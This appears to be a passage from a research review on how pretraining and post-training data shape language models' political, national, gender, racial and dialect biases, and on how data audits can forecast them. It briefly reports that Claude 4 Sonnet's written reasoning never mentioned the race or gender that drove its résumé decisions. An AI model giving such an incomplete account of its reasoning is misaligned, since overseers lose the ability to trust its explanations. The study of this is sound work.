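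The researchers gave the models 144 prompts about China in Chinese and compared their answers with those of the model without the extra pretraining. If the documents had no effect, each model would give the more pro-government answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model did so almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also raised the proportion, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 web documents said yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

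Pretraining text can therefore produce a political preference that survives post-training, at least when the post-training isn't aimed at removing it. The source of the text mattered more than the number of Chinese documents, which was the same for these models and so would not have predicted the differences between them.

The experiment trained the model on this text in concentrated form late in pretraining, whereas a developer would normally mix it with far more text of other kinds. To see how common such text is, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text. They found that 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or distributed, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The proportion reached 24% among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, so the text is much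 less diluted on the topics that matter here. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so an auditor who searched for state media by web address would have missed most of them.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries, in 114 languages, in pretraining data. Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models on 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers about its government tended to be in its own language, compared with answers in English. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if state media had influenced the models.

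In the best-known earlier experiment, which concerned American politics, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their paper, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used six collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or the discussion site Reddit. The team then measured how far the models agreed with 62 political statements and scored their social and economic views separately, each from −10 to 10.

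The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text. In the largest shift, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, and the amount of text was a poor guide to their size. Training RoBERTa for longer on a larger amount of partisan text did not push it to the extremes.

These leanings also affected how well the models detected hate speech against different groups. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same examples for each. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored 86.2 and the right-leaning one scored 86.9. These differences are small, but the shared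 hate-speech examples can't explain them.

In both experiments, researchers chose text with a strong slant. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the text that developers actually used for Olmo 3 and two other models. For each of eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, they scored the data as

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents).

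If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. The study scored the models with 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, collecting 2,160 answers per statement because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer.

The models' stances correlated with those in the data at 0.88 on average. For Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.92 in the base model and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. So opinions on policy, unlike preferences between countries, were visible before post-training. Perhaps this is because people often argue about welfare or migration on the web but rarely judge an imaginary incident between Canada and Indonesia.

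Each correlation is calculated from only eight policy areas, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.96 could be noise. A bigger problem for prediction is that the pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's opinions would therefore match another developer's data almost as well as the data it was trained on. Ceron and colleagues' result helps predict which policies a typical model will support, but is little help in predicting how two models will differ.

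Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in its supervised fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model's opinions kept the same direction and mostly differed in strength. The more one-sided fine-tuning data could explain this, but so could the model becoming better at answering questions.

Other evidence suggests that who makes a model affects its answers in ways that the language of its training text can't explain. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models each refused to answer 10% to 60% of them, while the five American models each refused at most 2.8%. The maker's country made much more difference than the prompt's language, though refusals were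 more common in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if Chinese training text were partly responsible. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive topics.

Pan and Xu think Chinese regulation is a likely cause, but note that their comparison can't prove it. The rules cover the lawfulness of training data and the screening and retraining of models, so companies may have complied at any stage. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages and then rate how positive each description was. The ratings varied with both the prompt's language and the company's region. A company's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and these researchers also could not separate the influences from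 outside the companies.

### Who supplies the preferences

If post-training changes a model's opinions, an auditor might hope to predict the change from the people who judged its answers. Those people are rarely representative of the world's population. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) mentions an early OpenAI model whose judges were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia.

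They followed four chatbots, built on Llama 2 or Mistral, through post-training. To see whose opinions the models shared, they used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers with the proportions of people who chose them. Their measure of agreement was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of proportions P and Q, with average M, this divergence is

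JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, while 70% of Americans and 30% of Jordanians say yes. Its agreement is then 0.99 with Americans and 0.81 with Jordanians.

Post-training moved all four chatbots closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but made little difference relative to Brazil, Germany and Australia. The nationality of the judges can't be the direct cause in most cases, because three of the chatbots learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from preferences supplied by people, and Meta has not released that data. GPT-4 may have passed on opinions from its own training to the other three, but an auditor looking for the people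 who judged their answers would have found none.

Even testing a reward model directly can give a wrong prediction of a chatbot's preferences. The developers of Starling, one of the chatbots, trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences and then used it to train Starling. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model with 554 opinionated questions about countries from Reddit, and it rated 99.4% of other countries lower than the United States. Starling did not seem to have acquired this preference. A reward model can only influence the kinds of answers a model produces during training, so its ratings of countries may have had little effect if few of the training prompts were about countries.

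The makeup of the post-training data better predicted how well the models worked in different languages. Tülu, a chatbot intended for English, was trained on about 1.3 million examples, 13% of them in other languages, and it got better at answering questions in most of the nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got worse in six of them. The two chatbots had different base models, which could also explain some of the difference. But Tülu also got worse in Bengali, which made up only 71 of its examples. As with pretraining, the makeup of the data seems to predict how well a model works for a group better than it predicts how the model treats that group.

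### Estimating a group's opinions

Researchers also use language models to estimate what a group thinks, so a model must represent disagreement within the group as well as the majority view. Post-training can make this harder. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) reported that models trained with human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. One OpenAI model, for example, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

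Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, measured a related effect by asking models what percentage of women would find each of 120 online comments toxic. They compared the estimates with the judgements of an average of about 55 women per comment. They separated a model's error into bias, which is how far its estimates are too high or too low on average, and variance, which is how much its estimates change when researchers ask again. The table gives results for the base and post-trained versions of two models, with percentages written as fractions.

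| Model | Bias: base | Bias: post-trained | Variance: base | Variance: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.009 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.017 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

Post-training made the estimates far more consistent but moved their average about 10 percentage points from the truth in Gemma and 9 in Ministral. The effect on accuracy depends on how many estimates a researcher averages. If the estimates are independent, the expected squared error for a comment after averaging k of them is

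bias² + variance / k.

If Gemma's bias were the same for every comment, a single estimate would typically be off by about 18 percentage points for the base model and 10 for the post-trained one. Averaging four or more estimates would make the base model the more accurate of the two, because averaging reduces its variance but not the post-trained model's bias. But errors on individual comments can cancel out in the average bias, so the base model may be less accurate than this suggests.

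Someone who tests a post-trained model repeatedly and gets nearly the same answer each time may therefore trust it too much. Amin and colleagues think safety training may lead models to call more comments toxic, but they call their evidence soft. The comparison covers one task and one large group, and the largest base model they tried gave usable answers for only 19 of the 120 comments.

Amin and colleagues also examined whether post-trained models are worse at estimating the views of smaller groups, using ratings of how safe chatbot conversations were. Errors were generally larger for groups that make up less of the US population, such as Black people compared with white people. All 16 models did worse as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. But several models did better as the group narrowed from Generation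 Z to Generation Z men with at most a high-school education. The researchers suggest that young men may be well represented in the training data, but they did not measure this. A group's share of the population is at best a rough substitute for its share of the data, and neither reliably predicts how well a model estimates that group's opinions.

### What private data leaves untested

Bladon and Bent can't say which part of post-training changed Qwen, because the companies they studied don't disclose enough about the process. Alibaba may have chosen examples that favour China, or the preference may be a side effect of training the model to be helpful or to avoid certain topics. To tell which, outsiders would need the examples, the preference data and a copy of the model from after each stage. To test whether the backgrounds of the people who rated a model's answers predict its opinions, they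 would also need to know who rated which answers and what instructions the company gave them.

Outsiders could still post-train copies of an open base model on preferences from people in different countries and test whether each copy's answers come to match the opinions of the people who supplied its training data. This would show whether such an effect is possible, but not what happened inside a particular company.

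Bladon and Bent recommend repeating their test on a model whose developers have released every stage. Olmo 3 would be a good choice, and the results would be especially interesting because its developers discarded examples reflecting "Chinese political values". But human judges didn't choose the preference pairs for its reasoning models, so testing Olmo 3 can't show how the makeup of a group of judges affects the result.

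## Hiring and other judgements of people: names, stated race and dialect

Most recent tests of interview decisions find that language models modestly favour women and Black applicants. If the models repeated the associations in their training text, they would probably favour men and White applicants instead. In the Dolma corpus, for example, most occupations appear more often with male words than female ones. Models are much harsher, however, towards people who write in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak.

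### How a matched-pair test works

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real entry-level vacancies, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time, along with the company, job title and location, and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

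The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. It treated both alike in all the others. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

The model accepted 91% of applicants overall, about 92% of those with White names and 90% of those with Black names. The gap looks larger in rejections, because the model turned down applicants with Black names about a quarter more often. Chance is very unlikely to explain this. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different decisions would split like coin tosses, and the number favoring the White name would typically differ from the number favoring the Black name by about √1,396, or 37, but the actual difference was 510. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 percentage points in a field experiment with human recruiters at 108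 large American companies.

A model with no average gap can still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the White applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black applicant in 904, a difference that chance could easily explain. But it treated the two applicants differently in 1,775 pairs, or 7% of the total. Some of these differences may be random, since models can answer identical requests differently, although the researchers chose settings meant to prevent this.

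### Tests that favour women and Black applicants

Anthropic's tests of its own Claude 2 model gave an early sign that models might favour these groups. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as loans, visas, parole and job offers, where a yes was always good for the person concerned. They varied the person's age, gender and race, either stating race and gender outright or implying them with a name.

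The score is the difference between the log-odds of a yes for a given person and those for a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Claude 2's scores were positive for women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and negative for people over 60. The racial advantages were much smaller when only a name implied the person's race, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that it could not legally consider these characteristics cut the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%.

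Most of the newer models tested by Gao and colleagues show gaps in the same direction. The table gives these gaps in percentage points for nine of the 14 models.

| Model | Released | Advantage by race | Advantage by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
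| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first shifted models from repeating the biases in their pretraining data to favouring minorities, and then towards neutrality. They did not test base models, so they could not check what the biases were before post-training. The only 2023 model in their sample had also been through post-training, and Claude 2, from the same year, already tended to favour minorities. The evidence for the move towards neutrality comes mainly from OpenAI's models.

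They also report that race and gender gaps are correlated across models, which they take as a sign of a common cause. The correlation in their figures is 0.31, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the sizes of the two gaps are almost unrelated among the newer models.

More realistic prompts can produce much larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on screening real IT résumés with names that implied race and gender. The models were instructed not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gaps were close to zero. Adding Meta's name, its location and a description of its culture raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. The same addition produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

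These gaps disappeared when the three models had to reason before answering. They returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with an older Claude model. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

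Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

They had more success by changing the model's internal representations. They averaged these lists of numbers for texts about each group, found the direction in which the averages differ, and moved every applicant to the midpoint along it:

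v′ = v − (v·u − b) u.

Here, v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the applicant's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If the average position is 3 for women and 1 for men, b is 2 and every applicant ends up at 2. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in the open models tested. It also worked when the résumé implied race through membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, which had also given applicants an advantage.

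### Why other tests disagree

Testing models on pay instead of interviews gives a different result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

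GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, estimated $899 more for men when acting as a recruiter. In the interview test by Gao and colleagues, it favoured women by 1.85 points.

Part of the reason is that the salary test changed descriptive words as well as names, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 résumés with the same descriptive words in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

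A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and men earn more on average. But whether to interview someone is a decision, and developers have an obvious reason to train models not to discriminate in decisions. This could explain why one model favours men when estimating salaries and women when choosing whom to interview, but neither study tested it.

The amount of information about the job may matter as well, because a detailed description gives a model more to judge by than a name. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), models that invented names for people in various occupations rarely chose female names for orthopaedic surgeons but usually did for gynaecologists. When the models scored résumés against a clear job description, there was little or no average gap between groups. By contrast, Gao and colleagues supplied little more than a job title, and Karvonen and Marks mostly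 left out detailed job descriptions.

Averages can hide differences here too. One model, Nemotron, gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names.

Earlier studies add to the disagreement. Keita and colleagues cite one in which models favoured White over Hispanic applicants when writing hiring emails, and acceptance rates varied across 820 prompt templates. In another, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. A test that reported only the average for all Black applicants could miss this difference.

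### Judging people by their dialect

People also reveal their background through the way they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise test from linguistics, in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. Without mentioning race in any prompt, they gave 12 language models pairs of tweets such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up", and measured which descriptions of the writer became more probable. They also used unpaired tweets, since people who write in different dialects often discuss different topics.

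For comparison, they asked the same models explicitly about African Americans. They call prejudice covert when dialect alone triggers it and overt when a stated race does.

The overt and covert stereotypes were often opposites. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 associated African Americans only with positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but associated writers of the dialect only with negative ones, such as "lazy". The covert stereotypes were most similar to those American students expressed in a 1933 survey, and were even more negative on average. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general dislike of non-standard writing couldn't fully explain the result.

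In the employment test, the models matched writers to occupations. They associated writers of African American English less with jobs in general, and more with jobs such as cook and guard than with professor and psychologist. An occupation's association with the dialect predicted its prestige only weakly (R² = 0.19), partly because the models also linked the dialect to music and entertainment.

In the criminal-justice tests, a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence.

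| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death for murder, instead of life | 27.7% | 22.8% |

No court decides cases this way, and a model that convicts 62% of people based on an unrelated tweet is unfit for the task. The useful figures are the differences of 6.6 and 4.9 points.

Larger models predicted text in the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. This is some evidence against the idea that models judge the dialect harshly because they were trained on too little of it to model it well.

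Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. Feedback training therefore seems to have widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes by making only the overt ones more favourable, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

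### Newer models

Most of the models in that study are now old, but newer models show the same prejudice. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested how 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, respond to names and dialect. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether the person is hireable. Giving the person in a short biography a Black name instead of a White one raised the share of "hireable" answers by 3.1 percentage points on average. Rewriting a self-introduction in African American English lowered it by 30.5 points. All 19 models showed both effects.

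The two figures come from different texts, so their ratio of about ten to one is only a rough guide. There were also just 15 pairs of self-introductions, written to include many features of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features strengthens the stereotypes, so someone who uses the dialect lightly might face a smaller penalty.

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily find. A lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" is easy to spot, but a dialect is harder to recognize as a sign of race. This explanation fits his other results on names, in which the models rated people with Black names as more hireable but scored them 6.0 points lower on self-discipline. However, Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for graduates of historically Black colleges, which suggests that the favourable treatment extends beyond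 names. The difference between stating race and implying it therefore can't fully explain the results.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets in both dialects from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured the gap between dialects with Cohen's d, the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated standard English as more articulate, with a d of about 0.6 to 0.7. Showing both versions together increased most of the gaps, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average d rose by 52%. The increase was less consistent in other Llama models, but it is still worrying for hiring, where a model may have to rank candidates.

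Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in did not remove the gaps, and often widened them in side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that overt prejudice is milder. But they named the dialect and showed the tweet, whereas Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group without showing any dialect. A model could easily describe African Americans positively and still rate a tweet poorly when told it is in African American English.

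The prejudice also extends beyond the United States. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested how models make housing-related judgements about speakers of African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and standard Nigerian English. They conclude that both the race associated with a variety of English and its prestige affect how models judge its speakers.

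### Reward models and dialect

In classic preference training, an assistant learns what to write from the scores a reward model gives its answers. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers in a dialect, the assistant learns to avoid that dialect. The assistant also gets worse guidance on how to answer people who write in the dialect if the reward model scores answers to their requests less accurately.

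Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 models for both problems. Five had learned by direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model. For these, the researchers calculated a score for answer y to request x as

log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

where π(y | x) is the probability of the answer after preference training and π_ref(y | x) is its probability before. A positive score means that training made the answer more likely.

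The test used 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. A program translated all of them into African American English by applying rules of grammar and spelling. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One request was for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234" in standard English but lower in the dialect.

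All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. They did so even when the request was in the dialect, so these scores would encourage an assistant to reply to such requests in standard English.

These results may partly reflect the translations, which contain spellings such as "deh" for "the". Speakers of the dialect rated some of the translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test is also imperfect, because most of the texts were tweets, which reward models don't normally score. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether reward models score the dialect lower than standard English when it is written as people actually write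 it.

### Does the dialect's share of the data explain it?

African American English is rare in pretraining data. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 public pretraining corpora with a program that recognizes the dialect. They found it in 0.007% of the documents in one version of RedPajama and 0.18% in another, and most of the other corpora fell in between. In a collection filtered for educational value, the figure was 0.0009%. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep standard English than the dialect.

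Even these figures are uncertain. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4, a widely used web corpus, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents the program picked out. They agreed with the program's labels least often when its confidence was highest. Many of the documents were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Some of the genuine examples were song lyrics, and a few texts came from companies' social-media accounts.

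Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. The three judges hardly agreed on which texts these were, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the general finding supports the explanation by Hofmann and colleagues, who think models learn the prejudice from web text that includes parodies of the dialect. They also think developers filter out open racism but use feedback data that lacks examples teaching a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. If they are right, adding more web text in the dialect could make the prejudice worse.

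The dialect is also rare in preference data. Mire and colleagues used the same kind of program to score the training data of 13 of their models on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, about the same as for ordinary standard English. In their figures, this score has a correlation of −0.30 (R² = 0.09) with the loss of accuracy in the dialect. Models whose data scored higher lost slightly less accuracy, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Two models with the same preference data but different base models preferred standard English by different amounts (d = 1.03 and d = 0.58), a difference that the preference data score could not have predicted.

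A score that hardly varies can't show what a large increase would do. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested this directly by giving copies of Llama 3 8B preference training on different data. One copy used standard English, another used the same data translated into African American English, and a third used an equal mixture. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated a trait with the dialect, using the average of

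log [ p(trait | text in African American English) / p(trait | same text in standard English) ].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after a tweet in the dialect and 0.1% after the standard version, the score for that pair is log 2, or about 0.69. An unbiased model would score 0 for every trait.

With matched texts, the average score across all traits rose by 0.16 after training entirely on the dialect, 0.11 after training on the mixture and 0.18 after training on standard English, so the dialect can't be the reason for the increase. A higher average is not necessarily an improvement, because it can mean that both "lazy" and "brilliant" became more strongly associated with the dialect. The overall pattern of biases from pretraining persisted in all three models.

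The dialect's near-absence from preference data is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. However, the result comes from one small model, and another language model produced the translations. The training also exposed the model to the dialect without directly teaching it to treat both dialects equally.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B equal treatment by fine-tuning it to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard version. This did not reliably remove the prejudice. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the traits but grew for others, including intelligence. Side-by-side comparisons also gave mixed results.

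### What a data audit would have forecast

An auditor who looked for stereotypes in pretraining text would probably have predicted that models would favor applicants whose names suggested they were men or White. That prediction would have been right for GPT-3.5-turbo's interview decisions but wrong for most newer models.

An audit of post-training data might have predicted these gaps better. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the gaps may arise because models overgeneralize from examples meant to counter racism or sexism, or because the people who rated answers had unusual preferences. An auditor who found many such examples could have guessed the direction of the gaps, but none of these studies traces the gaps to particular training data.

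Forecasting the size of these gaps would be even harder, because an auditor would need to know exactly what employers would ask the models. A company description changed Mistral's gap from 2 to 11 points with no change to its training data, and GPT-4o-mini favours women for interviews but men for pay.

Someone who read the dialect examples in the corpora might have guessed that models would be prejudiced against the dialect's speakers. Counting the examples would have helped less, because a small share suggests that a model will understand the dialect poorly, not that it will call its speakers lazy. Neither approach would have predicted a 30-point drop in hireability. A single forecast for Black applicants would also have been wrong about either their names or their dialect, because the two shift the same models' judgements in opposite directions.

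## What an audit of training data can find and what it misses

The forecasts that fail for hiring come from informal audits, in which someone looks for stereotypes in a corpus and expects the model to repeat them. A more careful auditor would define the groups, label the data, and measure each group's share of the data and what appears alongside it. They would then forecast the model's behaviour and check the forecast on groups or models not used to make it.

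### From defining groups to checking the forecast

Auditors usually start from the categories in discrimination law, such as sex, race and age, but other divisions may affect a model more. For chest X-ray models, the balance of imaging views mattered more than the balance of women and men. Auditors can measure how far a model separates such groups only by running it.

Few training datasets record who is in them, so auditors rely on programs to label the data. Even people agree only moderately on the ethnicity of those pictured in LAION-400M. A more serious problem arises when a group is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of the documents in a corpus are in a particular dialect, and a program recognizes 90% of them but also wrongly picks out 1% of the other documents. It will label 1.09% of the corpus as being in the dialect, about eleven times the true share, and 92% of those labels will be wrong.

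An auditor who knows the program's error rates can correct the figure. If q is the share that the program reports, s is the fraction of the group's documents it recognizes, and f is the fraction of other documents it wrongly includes, then the true share is

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, this gives (1.09 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.1%. But the correction is very sensitive to errors in f. An auditor who thought f was 0.9% instead of 1% would get 0.21%, more than twice the true share. To tell 0.9% from 1% reliably, the auditor would have to check about 40,000 documents by hand.

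An auditor measuring shares and co-occurrences should count text as many times as it was used in training. The Olmo 3 team repeated its best web pages up to seven times, so counting each page once would give the wrong proportions. The auditor should also count each training stage separately.

A useful forecast gives a number, a margin of error and the prompt it applies to, and the auditor records it before anyone runs the model. Unlike "The model will be biased against women," the forecast "Women will appear in 20% to 30% of the pictures of engineers" is specific enough to be proved wrong. An auditor who counted all of Stable Diffusion's training captions, instead of only those that don't mention gender, would have made that forecast and been wrong.

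The difficulty of the final check depends on what the auditor holds back. The formula from Longpre and colleagues predicted results for randomly chosen training runs much better than for new mixtures of languages. The auditor should also make the same forecast using a different developer's data. If that works almost as well, as it probably would for Olmo 3's political opinions, a successful forecast is weak evidence about the effect of this particular dataset.

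### What inspection finds

Data audits work best when something is missing from the data altogether. For example, anyone with a list of the training languages could have predicted that the speech models Zolkepli tested would do badly on unlisted languages.

Inspection can also uncover mislabelled material, such as the English recordings that Whisper's developers had counted as Welsh. But they knew to check the Welsh data because the model's Welsh translation score was unexpectedly bad. Without such a clue, an auditor would have to sample every language.

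An audit can also show what a developer's filters remove. The 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested include programs that identify a text's language, small classifiers that compare it with trusted sources or look for toxic content, and large language models that rate its quality. Any of these filters can affect how much of a group's text is kept, even if its criteria don't mention the group.

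In the best-known study, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to American high-school newspapers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The same review explains that minority dialects and small languages can disappear from training data because language-identification programs are unreliable for them and because some filters discard text that doesn't resemble a reference collection.

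A filter lowers a group's share of the dataset if it removes that group's documents at a higher rate than everyone else's. Suppose a group writes 2% of 10,000 documents, and a filter keeps 20% of the group's documents and 40% of the rest. The filter keeps 40 of the group's 200 documents and 3,920 of the other 9,800, so the group's share falls to about 1%. An auditor who sees only the final dataset can measure that 1% but can't tell that the filter halved the group's share, so the audit needs the data from before and after each filter.

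Filters don't reliably remove hostile text about groups either. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) trained a quality classifier on 50,000 documents considered good and 50,000 random documents from Common Crawl. Most of the harmful sentences remained after quality filtering. The filters affected mentions of men most, and the researchers could not attribute this to the removal of abuse because so much harmful text remained. An auditor of this dataset would have been wrong to assume that "high-quality" data was safe or that filtering mainly removed mentions of minorities.

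### How many of the worst cases an audit catches

Suppose an auditor ranks 200 occupations by how strongly the training data links them to men, and flags the top 20. Someone then tests the model and finds the 20 occupations for which its output skews most towards men. How many of those 20 occupations did the auditor flag?

The two measures had a correlation of 0.80 in the tests of Stable Diffusion. If both are roughly normally distributed, an occupation whose skew in the data is x standard deviations above the mean will have a skew in the model that averages 0.8x standard deviations above the mean. Individual occupations will vary around this value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.80²), or 0.6.

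The top tenth of a normal distribution starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. An occupation that just makes the auditor's list has an expected skew in the model of 1.03 standard deviations, which is below that cut-off, and a 33% chance of being among the model's worst 20. For an occupation 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in the data, the chance is 88%. The average across all flagged occupations is 56%, so the auditor catches about 11 of the 20 worst, misses about 9, and flags about 9 others.

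The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last column shows how many categories the auditor would have to flag to catch 90% of the worst ones.

| Correlation between data and model | Worst tenth caught by flagging the top tenth | Categories to flag to catch 90% of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 19% |

The first row is close to Whisper's result for translation, where the correlation with hours of training data was about 0.49, and the last row is close to its result for transcription, where the correlation was about 0.91.

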